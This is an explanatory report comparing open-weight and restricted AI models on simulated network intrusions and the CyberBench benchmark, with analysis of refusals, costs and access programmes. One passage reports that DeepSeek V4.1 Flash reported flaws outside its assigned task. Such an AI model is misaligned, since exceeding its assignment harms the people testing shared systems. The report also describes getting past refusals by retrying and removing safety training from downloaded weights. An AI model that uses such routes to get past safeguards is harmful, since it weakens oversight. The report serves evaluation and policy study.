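# Open Chinese models and closed American models at hacking simulated networks: the Vals AI test of November 2026

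## Open-weight models, restricted models and simulated networks

In November 2026, Wired reported a test in which Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, had several models try to break into two simulated company networks. An OpenAI model available only to approved customers reached about 81% of the goals, and a Chinese model from DeepSeek that anyone can download reached about 73% for a few dollars per attempt, according to *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, Mediafax's Romanian summary of the article. The result drew attention because OpenAI and Anthropic had limited access to their strongest hacking models so that defenders could repair flaws before such abilities became common.

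### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly small program that uses them to produce text. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers and sells access, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the file so that anyone can copy, run and alter it.

The word "anyone" needs qualifying. GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, or roughly 750 gigabytes at one byte each. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Models this large don't run on a laptop, but renting the necessary machines is an ordinary purchase, and hosting companies run open models for paying customers without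 the developer's involvement.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* the control developers lose when they publish a model's weights. While the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor customers' requests, screen traffic automatically, ban accounts, fix safeguards that people have bypassed and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. Publication permanently ends this control because the copies are on machines the developer cannot see. GLM-5.3's page showed about 410,000 downloads in a month and linked to 37 compressed versions. All of these copies would keep working even if Z.ai deleted the page.

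Downloaded models keep one safeguard, their training to decline harmful requests, because its effect is in the weights. It is weak protection, since a person who has the weights can often remove it with further training. AISI's testers did not need to retrain DeepSeek V4 Pro. It occasionally refused one of the institute's shorter tasks, mostly in reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its finished form), and the testers got past this by trying again a few times.

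There are good reasons to publish anyway. An organisation can run an open-weight model privately without sending data to the developer, adapt it to its own work, and keep using the same version after the developer releases a new one. Some safety research also needs the weights themselves. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (October 2026), the leading American companies mostly keep their most powerful models behind their own services, while Chinese developers have embraced open weights, which users like because they are cheap and easy to adapt.

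An open-weight model may be closed for its first few weeks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Once Z.ai released the weights, it could no longer withdraw them.

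### Restricted models and OpenAI's Daybreak programme

A restricted model is a closed model, or a version of one with relaxed safeguards, that the developer offers only to users it has approved. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak.

OpenAI's screening software can block a security-related request whatever the model would have answered, and the model itself may decline because of its training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published on 10 August, announced two Daybreak tiers that address these refusals. Daybreak Blue gave approved users GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship general-purpose model at the time, without the usual screening of security requests. Daybreak Red gave them GPT-5.6 Cyber, a separate model that OpenAI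 built by training Sol further to find flaws, write exploits (working code that makes use of a flaw) and refuse less.

OpenAI measured the difference with an internal set of advanced requests, such as ones for chains of exploits or ways around a login. Ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, Sol under Blue 2.0%, and GPT-5.6 Cyber 95.0%. Removing the screening barely raised the completion rate because the model itself still refused most of these requests. OpenAI chose the requests for being risky, so the 2.0% doesn't show how Blue handles routine defensive work. Much of what Red added was fewer refusals rather than greater skill. On another internal test, which scored models on finding flaws in a body of code and reporting them well, GPT-5.6 Cyber did worse than ordinary Sol, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

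Approval involves identity checks, monitoring, legal attestations and limits on use. Individuals can apply for Blue and need a physical security key, while Red is for approved organisations. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI gave selected Red customers access to GPT-6 Cyber and opened GPT-5.6 Cyber to all Red customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" on its own scale of dangerous capabilities, one level above the "High" it had given GPT-5.6 Cyber. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes GPT-6 Cyber as a version of GPT-6 Astra with extra training for security work.

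"Daybreak Blue" is an alias rather than a model, according to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Daybreak Blue*, and requests sent to it went by default to GPT-5.6 Sol. By late November the programme covered many more models, and OpenAI listed the rules for each on its help page. Blue and Red customers both get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but only Red customers get fewer from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval on top of Red.

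Mediafax calls the restricted model in the Vals AI test "GPT-6 Sol Daybreak", which suggests that it was the general-purpose GPT-6 Sol with reduced refusals rather than GPT-6 Cyber. If so, the public can also use the American model that was tested, under standard safeguards, and OpenAI had a more specialised model that it restricts more tightly.

### How a model works as an agent

A model on its own only produces text. To attack a network it has to run commands, so it needs agent software (often called a harness) that connects it to tools. The software gives the model a goal and a description of the tools, which usually include a command line on a starting machine. The model writes a command, and the software runs it and returns whatever the machine printed. The model then writes the next command based on that output. Each exchange is called a turn, and an attack may take hundreds. OpenAI's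 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two widely used examples of agent software, began as tools for programmers.

The model retains nothing between turns, so the software has to resend the record of its work each time. Agents therefore use many tokens, the units of text (a short word or a piece of a longer one) by which developers measure and price a model's work. On CyberBench, a hacking test that Vals AI runs separately from its simulated networks, GPT-6 Sol used 3.5 million tokens per task in about twelve minutes, or nearly 5,000 a second. GLM-5.3 outputs only 115 a second, according to Z.ai's model card, so most of GPT-6 Sol's tokens almost certainly came from rereading its own earlier work.

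Every test therefore limits turns, tokens, hours or money, and the limit affects the score. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short tasks and 100 million per run on its simulated networks. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Time limits can matter as much as token limits. ExploitGym has 869 tasks, each requiring a working exploit for a given flaw. In Z.ai's own runs, Kimi K3 solved 36 of them with two hours per task and 70 with six. On ExploitBench, a harder test of the same kind, OpenAI found that the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Cyber narrowed when it raised the limit from 300 turns to 600.

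So a percentage means little without its budget. The longest attacks in the recent tests take many hours. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against a hardened network that AISI built took 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168.

### Single flaws, whole networks and the stages of an intrusion

Each task in ExploitGym and CyberBench gives the agent one piece of software with one weakness, which it has to find or exploit. Such tasks are cheap to run by the hundred and easy to mark, but they leave out most of what an intruder does, as Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) complain in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai.

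Liu and colleagues describe an attack as a sequence of stages, and later sections use their names. In reconnaissance, the attacker maps what the target exposes to the internet. In initial access, the attacker uses a flaw in one of those exposed services to run commands on a machine, which becomes the foothold. Privilege escalation turns a limited account on that machine into an administrator's. Evasion means keeping antivirus software and other defences from cutting off the attacker's access. In lateral movement, the attacker moves from the first machine to others in the network, often using passwords found along the way. The attack ends when the attacker controls whatever the attack was aimed at, which may be one database or the entire network. The stages after initial access are together called post-exploitation.

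A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent can attempt a whole attack. Designers usually divide the attack into checkable objectives, such as reaching a particular machine, so that an agent that completes only some of them gets partial credit. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. NIST, the American standards agency, used the same range to evaluate Kimi K3. AISI points out that when a model stalls after step 11, evaluators cannot tell from the record whether it lacked the hacking skill for step 12 or just lost track of a long task.

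AgentCyberRange, which Liu and colleagues released in June 2026, is fairly typical of such tests. The first part has 15 real web applications with a total of 110 vulnerabilities. Some were already public, some were unknown to the software's makers, and the researchers planted others. The second part has 8 ranges built to resemble company networks, with 156 internal machines in all. These networks include internal wikis, servers for building and releasing software, and AI applications. Many of the services have no flaws, and the agent cannot reach most machines directly, so it has to work out which machines lead to others. Some ranges also have antivirus software or decoy machines meant to catch intruders.

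GPT-5.5 running in Codex did best of the six systems tested, solving 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the post-exploitation tasks. With fuller hints, such as a map of the network and the identity of known flaws, the figures rose to 33.0% and 46.3%. The systems missed hidden pages, performed inconsistently from run to run, and fell for the decoys. Some of the difference between the 31.7% in June and the 81% in November is surely progress, but the networks and objectives also differed, and the effect of the hints shows how much a score can change with the same model.

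Most ranges are also easier than a real network in that they are less well defended. AISI says its earlier ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts.

### The models that recur

| Model | Developer | Access | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Restricted | April 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Open-weight | April 2026 |
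| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Open-weight | 16 June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Closed; fewer refusals under Daybreak Blue or Red | Limited preview in June 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Open-weight | Mid-July 2026; weights due at the end of the month |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open-weight | 14 August 2026; weights two weeks later |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Closed; fewer refusals under Red only | In use by October 2026 |
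| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | Closed; fewer refusals under Blue or Red | In use by November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Closed; fewer refusals under Red only | In use by November 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Open-weight | In use by December 2026 |

The date for GLM-5.2 comes from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models. GPT-6 Astra arrived later than OpenAI had planned. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in early August it was delaying the release because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing.

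The same model name can also refer to more than one build. Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with a build of DeepSeek V4 Pro labelled 0813, presumably for 13 August, whereas AISI had tested V4 Pro before the end of July. The list also goes out of date quickly. Moonshot has already followed Kimi K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it first sold through its own service while promising to publish the weights by 4 November, as the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted.

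## The Vals AI test of November 2026

Wired reported the test in *Free Chinese AI Models Are Getting Scary Good at Hacking*. The scores, costs and network descriptions given here come from press summaries of that article. The fullest is *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026), published on 10 November by the Kyrgyz news site K-News. Mediafax adds the objective counts for the harder network, and *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, from the Russian technology site The Geek, adds more of what Vals AI's staff said. The summaries agree wherever they overlap, but this is weak confirmation because they all retell the same article. Vals AI's *Independent AI evaluation for government* confirms that the company's security programme includes agents in realistic network environments, but the scores on that page come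 from other tests.

### One company, then two

In the easier scenario, the model had to get into a company network that outsiders could reach through a public website. In the harder one, it had to break into one company to reach another's network, as real attackers do when they compromise a supplier to get at its customers. The harder scenario had 31 objectives. The coverage doesn't give the number for the easier one or list the objectives.

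The public website makes the Vals AI test more complete in one respect than the range on which NIST and AISI ran Kimi K3. AISI's ranges give the agent initial network access at the start of the run, while the model in the Vals AI scenario had to find its own way in.

None of the accounts names the version of DeepSeek tested. It may have been either build of V4 Pro, or V4.1 Flash, which another tester was using before the end of November. The version could matter a lot. K-News reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 37.6% and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 63.2%. That difference is three times the gap between DeepSeek's and OpenAI's scores.

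According to K-News, the GLM model in the test was GLM 5.3 Flash, which completed only 20% of the objectives. Developers generally use "Flash" for a smaller and cheaper variant, so this was probably not the full GLM-5.3, and the result is weak evidence about that model. In K-News' figures, DeepSeek was the only Chinese model within ten points of OpenAI's. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 18 points behind, and GLM 5.3 Flash completed about a quarter as much as OpenAI's model. t3n's *Hacking-Skills* (2026), a short item from a German technology magazine, gives a different impression by describing Chinese open-weight models in the plural as almost level with OpenAI's best.

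| Model | Average over both scenarios | Two-company scenario | Token cost per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol through Daybreak | About 81% | 27 of 31 (87%) | $17–46 |
| DeepSeek, version not named | 73% | 21 of 31 (68%) | $2–3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 63.2% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 | 37.6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 20% | Not reported | Not reported |

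### Runs, budget, agent software and defences

The coverage also omits how many attempts each model had, how many tokens or hours it could use, which agent software ran it, and whether anything defended the networks. Each could change a model's score by more than eight points.

"27 of 31" could be the result of a single run, the best of several, or a rounded average. If each model had a single run and the 31 objectives were independent of one another, the difference between 27 and 21 would be slightly under two standard errors, close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the objectives were surely not independent, since a model that can't get past one machine loses every objective behind it. One unlucky step could therefore account for the whole difference. A gap of six objectives would be much harder to attribute to chance with ten runs per model, the number that evaluators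 gave Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones".

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges with different budgets. Performance rose with the logarithm of the computing used, so each doubling added roughly the same amount, and AISI saw no plateau. A test that stops every model at the same number of tokens therefore favours expensive models. At equal cost, DeepSeek could have worked about twelve times as long as GPT-6 Sol, or between three and four doublings.

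The costs are the only clue to how long the runs were. A 100-million-token run with DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $1.19 at the prices AISI used, so $2–3 would have paid for about 170 to 250 million tokens. That would be a generous budget, but the estimate is a guess because Vals AI may have used another version and prices may have changed.

Agent software can matter even more. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes a test of 18 models by Booz Allen, an American defence contractor. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13. When Booz Allen connected it to software designed for attacks, the model rivalled Mythos, which had been 67 points ahead. Booz Allen hadn't connected Chinese or other open-weight models to such software. If Vals AI ran every model in one plain program, its scores may be some way below what a determined attacker could get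 from DeepSeek, and perhaps also below what OpenAI's customers get from GPT-6 Sol in Codex.

As for defences, the coverage mentions none. That doesn't prove there weren't any, but a range without them would be nothing unusual.

### The 19-point gap inside the average

K-News and The Geek both describe the 81% and the 73% as averages over two tests. If the tests counted equally, the OpenAI model scored about 75% on the single-company network (2 × 81 − 87, its score on the two-company network), and DeepSeek scored about 78% (2 × 73 − 68). These two figures are inferred and don't appear in any of the accounts.

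They do fit Mediafax's report that DeepSeek matched or slightly beat the American model on some tasks and that the differences were clearer in the two-company scenario. DeepSeek would then have trailed by 19 points on the harder network and led by about three on the easier one, producing the overall gap of eight points.

Vals AI might instead have pooled all the objectives and calculated one percentage, which would give the larger network more weight. DeepSeek would still be ahead on the single-company network unless that network had more than about 44 objectives. This seems unlikely, because it was the easier scenario and the harder one had 31.

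The OpenAI model must have done worse on the easier network than on the harder one, because it scored 87% on the harder one and averaged 81% overall. This holds however the two scores were weighted. The coverage gives no explanation. The single-company network may have had few objectives, so that each miss lowered the score more, or one difficult machine near the website may have stopped some runs early. The model may also have refused to do something on that network. Any of these would make the easier scenario a poor measure of how the two models compare in skill.

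The eight-point gap depends on the mix of networks in the test, so its exact size may not mean much. Adding another simple website would have shrunk the gap, and adding another pair of linked companies would probably have widened it. The 19-point figure is more informative, although it comes from a single network.

### From objectives to finished attacks

Partial credit also makes it hard to tell how often a model would complete the attack. An intruder who needs the second company's database gains little from completing 21 objectives if reaching the database requires the 22nd.

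A simple model, which may not match Vals AI's network, shows how the two can differ. In this model, the 31 objectives form a chain, the agent has the same chance *q* of completing each objective it reaches, and the run ends at the first failure. The expected number of completed objectives is then *q* + *q*² + … + *q*³¹, and the chance of completing all of them is *q*³¹.

| Failure rate per step | Average steps completed, of 31 | Runs that complete every step |
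| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9% | About 27 | 76% |
| 2.5% | About 21 | 46% |

A failure rate of 0.9% per step reproduces the OpenAI model's 27 objectives, and 2.5% reproduces DeepSeek's 21. The two models would perform almost equally on any single step, but over the whole chain the gap is 19 points in partial credit and 30 points in finished attacks. Small improvements in reliability therefore matter a great deal in long attacks, for both open-weight and closed models. If DeepSeek's next version cut its failure rate to 0.9%, the gap would vanish.

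Real networks have a few hard steps and many easy ones, so the average number of steps a model passes may be a poor guide to how often it finishes. If DeepSeek always passed the first 21 steps and always failed the 22nd, it would average 21 without ever finishing. It would also average 21 if it finished about two-thirds of its runs and passed no steps in the rest. Its reported score is therefore compatible with any completion rate from zero to 68%. For the OpenAI model, the range is zero to 87%.

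Kimi K3's results on "The Last Ones" are a partial check on the chain model. On average it reached step 17 of 32, according to NIST, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. Under the chain model, an average of 17 means that about 4.2% of attempts at each step fail and that one run in four finishes all 32 steps. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 finished one run in ten. A lower rate than predicted is what we would expect if a few hard steps stopped most of the runs, but ten runs are too few to tell whether that happened, because the chain model would produce one finish or none in nearly a quarter of such sets of ten.

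### What the price difference buys

An attacker could make between 6 and 23 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with GPT-6 Sol, or about 12 using the midpoints of both price ranges. If attempts were independent, this would more than make up for DeepSeek's lower reliability. With a 46% chance of finishing on each attempt, the chance of at least one success would be about 70% in two attempts, 84% in three and 95% in five. Three attempts would cost $6–9 and be more likely to succeed than a single GPT-6 Sol run, which has an illustrative 76% chance.

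Attempts by the same model on the same network are not independent, because the model has the same knowledge and much the same habits in each run, and the network has the same defenses. Trying again helps if a run failed because the model mistyped something or lost track of a password, but another $3 run is unlikely to help if the model doesn't know the technique.

Both patterns appear in other tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that A Security, an Israeli company, gave seven models three runs each at finding flaws planted in web applications, with 14 flaws in each application. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% in every run, evidently 13 of the 14, but its three runs combined did not find them all, so it apparently missed the same flaw each time. If the misses had been random, the chance of missing the same flaw in all three runs would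 have been about 1 in 200. GLM 5.3 found only 86% per run, but its misses varied, and its three runs combined found every flaw.

On harder tasks, repetition seems to add less. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* ranks models on 100 private web targets, where a model gets credit only if it proves every stage of an attack. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21 of them, 17 on the first attempt and four on all later attempts combined. If it had a 17% chance of solving each target on every attempt, a second attempt at the remaining targets should have added about 14. In an extreme case, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on the hardened network that AISI built, according to Help Net Security.

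Retrying is also easier in a simulated network without penalties for alerts, because the tenth attempt starts under the same conditions as the first. A company with a competent security team may block the attacker's address or change a password after the first failure.

The price difference probably matters more to someone attacking many companies than to someone attacking one. An attacker with a single valuable target would readily pay $46. But one attempt on each of 10,000 companies would cost $20,000–30,000 with DeepSeek and $170,000–460,000 with GPT-6 Sol. Those attempts would also be closer to independent than repeated attempts on one company, since different companies have different weaknesses.

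K-News attributes the low cost to people being able to run open-weight models on their own hardware without paying a developer for access. This can't be the whole explanation, because the $2–3 is the cost of tokens, which suggests that Vals AI paid a hosting service or DeepSeek itself by the token. Someone who runs the model privately pays for machines instead, as the security company Edera points out in *Beyond the Safeguards*, and machines cost money even when idle. For a handful of attempts, private hosting might well cost more than GPT-6 Sol.

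Open-weight models are not always cheap, either. In A Security's test, each confirmed flaw cost $0.81 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $31.85 with GPT-5.6 Sol. With GLM 5.3 it cost $10.49, slightly more than the $9.54 with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures cover only part of the system's work, and A Security priced GLM at Z.ai's official rates but used actual spending for the others. Even so, the very large savings seem specific to DeepSeek.

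### GPT-6 Sol was not OpenAI's strongest model

K-News and The Geek call the winning model "Daybreak", after the access programme, and The Geek describes it as OpenAI's most advanced model for security tasks. Mediafax and t3n call it "GPT-6 Sol Daybreak". All three accounts that report costs attribute the $17–46 to GPT-6 Sol, so Vals AI almost certainly tested GPT-6 Sol with reduced refusals.

GPT-6 Cyber doesn't fit the description because it is a version of Astra, not Sol. Selected customers also got it only five days before K-News summarised the Wired article. Vals AI could have had it earlier, as some security teams did, but then every account would have the model's name wrong.

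It is less clear which tier of Daybreak Vals AI used, since both include GPT-6 Sol. In August, OpenAI recommended Blue for work such as code review and malware analysis, and reserved exploit validation and security testing for Red. SiliconANGLE noted at the time that Blue did not support checking whether a newly discovered flaw was exploitable, which is a large part of breaking into a network. A model that refused as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did under Blue in OpenAI's August test is very unlikely to have reached 27 of 31 objectives. Either Vals AI had Red access, or OpenAI had relaxed Blue by November, or the steps of a network attack look less suspicious than the requests in that test, so the model refuses them less often. If the model sometimes refused, the 81% figure understates its skill, and the true gap to DeepSeek is wider.

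t3n calls GPT-6 Sol Daybreak the most capable OpenAI model known. That is very probably wrong. OpenAI restricts the relaxed version of GPT-6 Astra more tightly, a sign that it considers Astra more dangerous than Sol. Astra's results elsewhere point the same way, including its success on AISI's hardened network. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same range, so the size of the difference is unknown. The coverage also has no scores for Anthropic's or Google's models on the two Vals AI networks.

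### Is DeepSeek almost as capable?

K-News opens by claiming that open-weight models can now hack networks almost as effectively as leading closed ones. This is fair for DeepSeek and GPT-6 Sol on these two networks, measured by partial credit. DeepSeek earned 90% of GPT-6 Sol's average score. In the two-company scenario it earned 78%, which makes "almost" a stretch, and it is unclear from the coverage whether DeepSeek ever reached the second company's most valuable machines.

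The claim lacks support if it is about the best closed models. The Straits Times reported that in tests by the AI security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten attack scenarios and GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen, although the two sets of scenarios differed. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on a combined index of hacking tests, at a level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The Vals AI result is compatible with that estimate, but its eight-point gap could represent six months of progress or six weeks. Determining which would require scores for older closed models on the same two networks.

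Nikil Ravi, a researcher at Vals AI, made a more careful claim than the headlines. According to The Geek, he said that models anyone can download are starting to catch up with the best closed models, which are available only through trusted-access programmes. "Starting to catch up" fits the evidence well, but "the best" has the same problem as t3n's description of GPT-6 Sol.

Rayan Krishnan, who runs Vals AI, argued that low costs give defenders, as well as attackers, a strong reason to choose open-weight models. This is a reasonable argument for a company that wants to test its own network after every change, which it can afford to do at a few dollars per run. But defenders also need an agent that keeps to its instructions. In A Security's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported flaws outside its assigned task in at least 4.5% of cases, compared with less than 2.5% for the other models. This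 wouldn't bother an attacker, but it might be a problem for a company testing a system it shares with a supplier.

According to K-News, the Vals AI researchers also believe that open-weight models eliminate the head start that restricted releases were supposed to give defenders. The two scenarios alone don't establish this. They show that a downloadable model can do much of what GPT-6 Sol does, but GPT-6 Sol was not the model OpenAI restricted most.

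Alex Zenla, a co-founder of Edera, said that open-weight models can already contribute to advanced attacks, but warned that American laboratories may have better unreleased systems, according to Mediafax. Edera has an interest in the subject because it sells security products to companies that run such models, but the warning supports a less alarming reading of the test. Wired reported that criminals often use older models, open and closed, because these are cheaper and easier to work with, and that experts disagree about how much AI has changed the attacks themselves.

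## CyberBench: how refusals and agent software change a score

Vals AI also runs CyberBench, a benchmark that does not involve breaking into networks. Its public table lists some closed models both with and without their usual restrictions. The difference between a model's two scores shows how much the score depends on who is using the model.

### Crashing a program and repairing it

Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) describes version 1.1, which has 116 tasks built from real flaws in open-source software. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a service that feeds large numbers of inputs into programs until something crashes. Most are errors in how a program handles memory.

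In 60 of the tasks, the agent has to write a file that makes a program crash. It gets the source code and a compiled copy of the program but no description of the flaw. The grader opens the file in the flawed version of the program and in a version that the maintainers have repaired. The agent passes if only the flawed version crashes, which rules out files that crash the program through an unrelated bug.

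In the other 56, the agent gets the source code, a file that triggers the crash and the crash report, and has to repair the code. The grader compiles the result, checks that the file no longer causes the error, and compares the program's behaviour with the maintainers' version on inputs the agent hasn't seen. Vals AI notes that some patches pass even though they only block the path to the crash, while the maintainers fixed a broader fault.

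A file that crashes a program proves that a flaw exists, but it doesn't give an attacker control of the machine. Vals AI also says that most CyberBench tasks leave out web security, malware analysis and network intrusion. Doing well on CyberBench evidently doesn't guarantee skill at breaking into networks. Kimi K3 scored 75.24% on CyberBench, slightly more than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but only about half of DeepSeek's score on Vals AI's simulated networks. GLM 5.3 Flash scored 67.86% on CyberBench and 20% on the simulated networks.

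### The table of 5 November 2026

The table has 48 entries, led by a model called Wonder at 80.36%. These are the ones that matter most for comparing open-weight and closed models:

| Entry | Score | Cost per task | Time per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | 77.98% | $1.34 | 12 min 14 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.31% | $3.05 | 10 min 47 s |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76.25% | $0.13 | 15 min 50 s |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.48% | $1.25 | 32 min 39 s |
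| Kimi K3 | 75.24% | $2.13 | 30 min 44 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (CVP) | 74.58% | $4.17 | 23 min 2 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.69% | $0.11 | 13 min 50 s |
| Daybreak Blue | 72.98% | $3.97 | 11 min 50 s |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.08% | $2.69 | 30 min 18 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.36% | $2.85 | 18 min 11 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.07% | $1.84 | 4 min 10 s |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 39.29% | $0.29 | 3 min 42 s |

GPT-6 Sol beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by about four points at twelve times the price, which looks a lot like the result on the simulated networks. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna also scored higher than DeepSeek and cost two cents more per task. GLM 5.3 cost twice as much as GPT-6 Sol, so open weights didn't guarantee a low price here either.

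Gaps of three or four points may also mean little. "Daybreak Blue" is by default GPT-5.6 Sol with lighter screening, yet it scored 3.3 points below ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. Lighter screening is unlikely to make a model worse at finding bugs, so the difference is probably variation between runs. GPT-6 Sol's lead over DeepSeek is only one point larger than this gap.

### Claude Opus 5.5 with and without approval

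CVP stands for Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic's counterpart to Daybreak. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), any customer can use its generally available models to review code and patch known problems, but the safeguards may block work such as validating exploits. The safeguards interrupt approved customers less often. There are three tiers: Defense Access, which individuals can also get; Red Team Access, for organisations that test networks by attacking them; and Specialized Access, for testing critical systems such as power grids. The CyberBench entry doesn't specify a tier.

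Approval raised Opus 5.5's score by 19 points. Vals AI counts a refusal as a failed task, and arithmetic on the published scores suggests which kind of task the models refused. The scores fit a plain average of two success rates, one for crash files and one for patches. Fifteen crash files are worth exactly as much as fourteen patches, so each score matches only a few combinations. Opus 5.5's 55.36% could be 15 crash files and 48 patches, 30 and 34, or one of two less likely pairs with even fewer patches. The splits below are inferred this way, using the combination with the most patches for each score because developers allow all users to patch.

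| Entry | Crash files, of 60 | Patches, of 56 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (CVP) | 37 | 49 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 48 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 46 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 44 |

If this is right, approval let Opus 5.5 produce 22 more crash files and one more patch. We would expect this if the safeguards interrupted attempts to trigger flaws but not repairs. Approved Opus 5.5 would also match DeepSeek to within one patch. Anthropic warns that approved users may still run into some refusals, so 74.58% could slightly understate the model's ability.

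### Why GPT-6 Astra came 45th

GPT-6 Astra finished 43 places below GPT-6 Sol. Refusals very probably explain nearly all of this.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the public version can review and patch code but will refuse more advanced tasks, such as creating proof-of-concept exploits. A crash file is a mild form of proof of concept. Astra's score is exactly what a model would get for 46 patches and no crash files. The next combination that gives the same score is 15 crash files and 32 patches, which would make Astra far worse at patching than models that scored well below it in OpenAI's own tests.

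Astra's average time of 4 minutes 10 seconds per task, the second-shortest in the table, also fits this explanation. If it gave up on the 60 crash tasks almost immediately, it would have spent about eight and a half minutes on each patch, not far from GPT-5.6 Sol's average.

Astra is also one of four entries with no token count, along with GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max. All four scores are consistent with producing no crash files. A score would match that pattern by chance about one time in fifteen, so the chance of all four doing so is roughly 1 in 50,000. This doesn't by itself prove that the models refused, because a technical fault that stopped every crash task would produce the same results. But OpenAI had announced Astra's refusals in advance. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning's score is also consistent with producing no crash files, but it used 7.69 million tokens and 50 minutes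 per task, so it seems to have tried and failed.

Lack of skill is a poor explanation for Astra's result. When OpenAI tested it without production safeguards, Astra solved 42.4% of the tasks on ExploitGym, against 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored 88.0% on SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test, against 55.9% for the older model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found a substantial improvement over the older model on attacks against current software and hardware, though neither model solved any of the hardest challenges. If Astra had matched GPT-6 Sol's 40 crash files, its CyberBench score would have been about 74%.

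### What a model can do and what a user can get

A model that solved every patching task perfectly but refused all the crash tasks would score 50% on CyberBench and rank 41st. A model that could solve every task of both kinds perfectly would rank below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash if it refused 32 of the 60 crash tasks. The table can therefore rank a stronger model below a weaker one even if the grading is correct. It puts Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's small and cheap line, 20 points above ordinary Opus 5.5.

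This makes sense for choosing a product, since a security team that can't get Astra to produce a crash file has no use for its ability to do so. But Astra's 41% is almost no guide to what the model can do, or to what an approved customer could do with it. Opus 5.5 scored 74.58% with approved access, which is much closer to a measure of its skill, and 55.36% without it, which is what an ordinary customer gets just by asking.

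Users can get an open-weight model to do nearly everything it is capable of, because those who run it privately face no outside screening and can often train away the refusals that remain. DeepSeek's score of 73.69% is therefore a reasonable estimate of both what the model can do and what users can get it to do, at least with the simple agent software that Vals AI used. The same is true of GLM 5.3's score.

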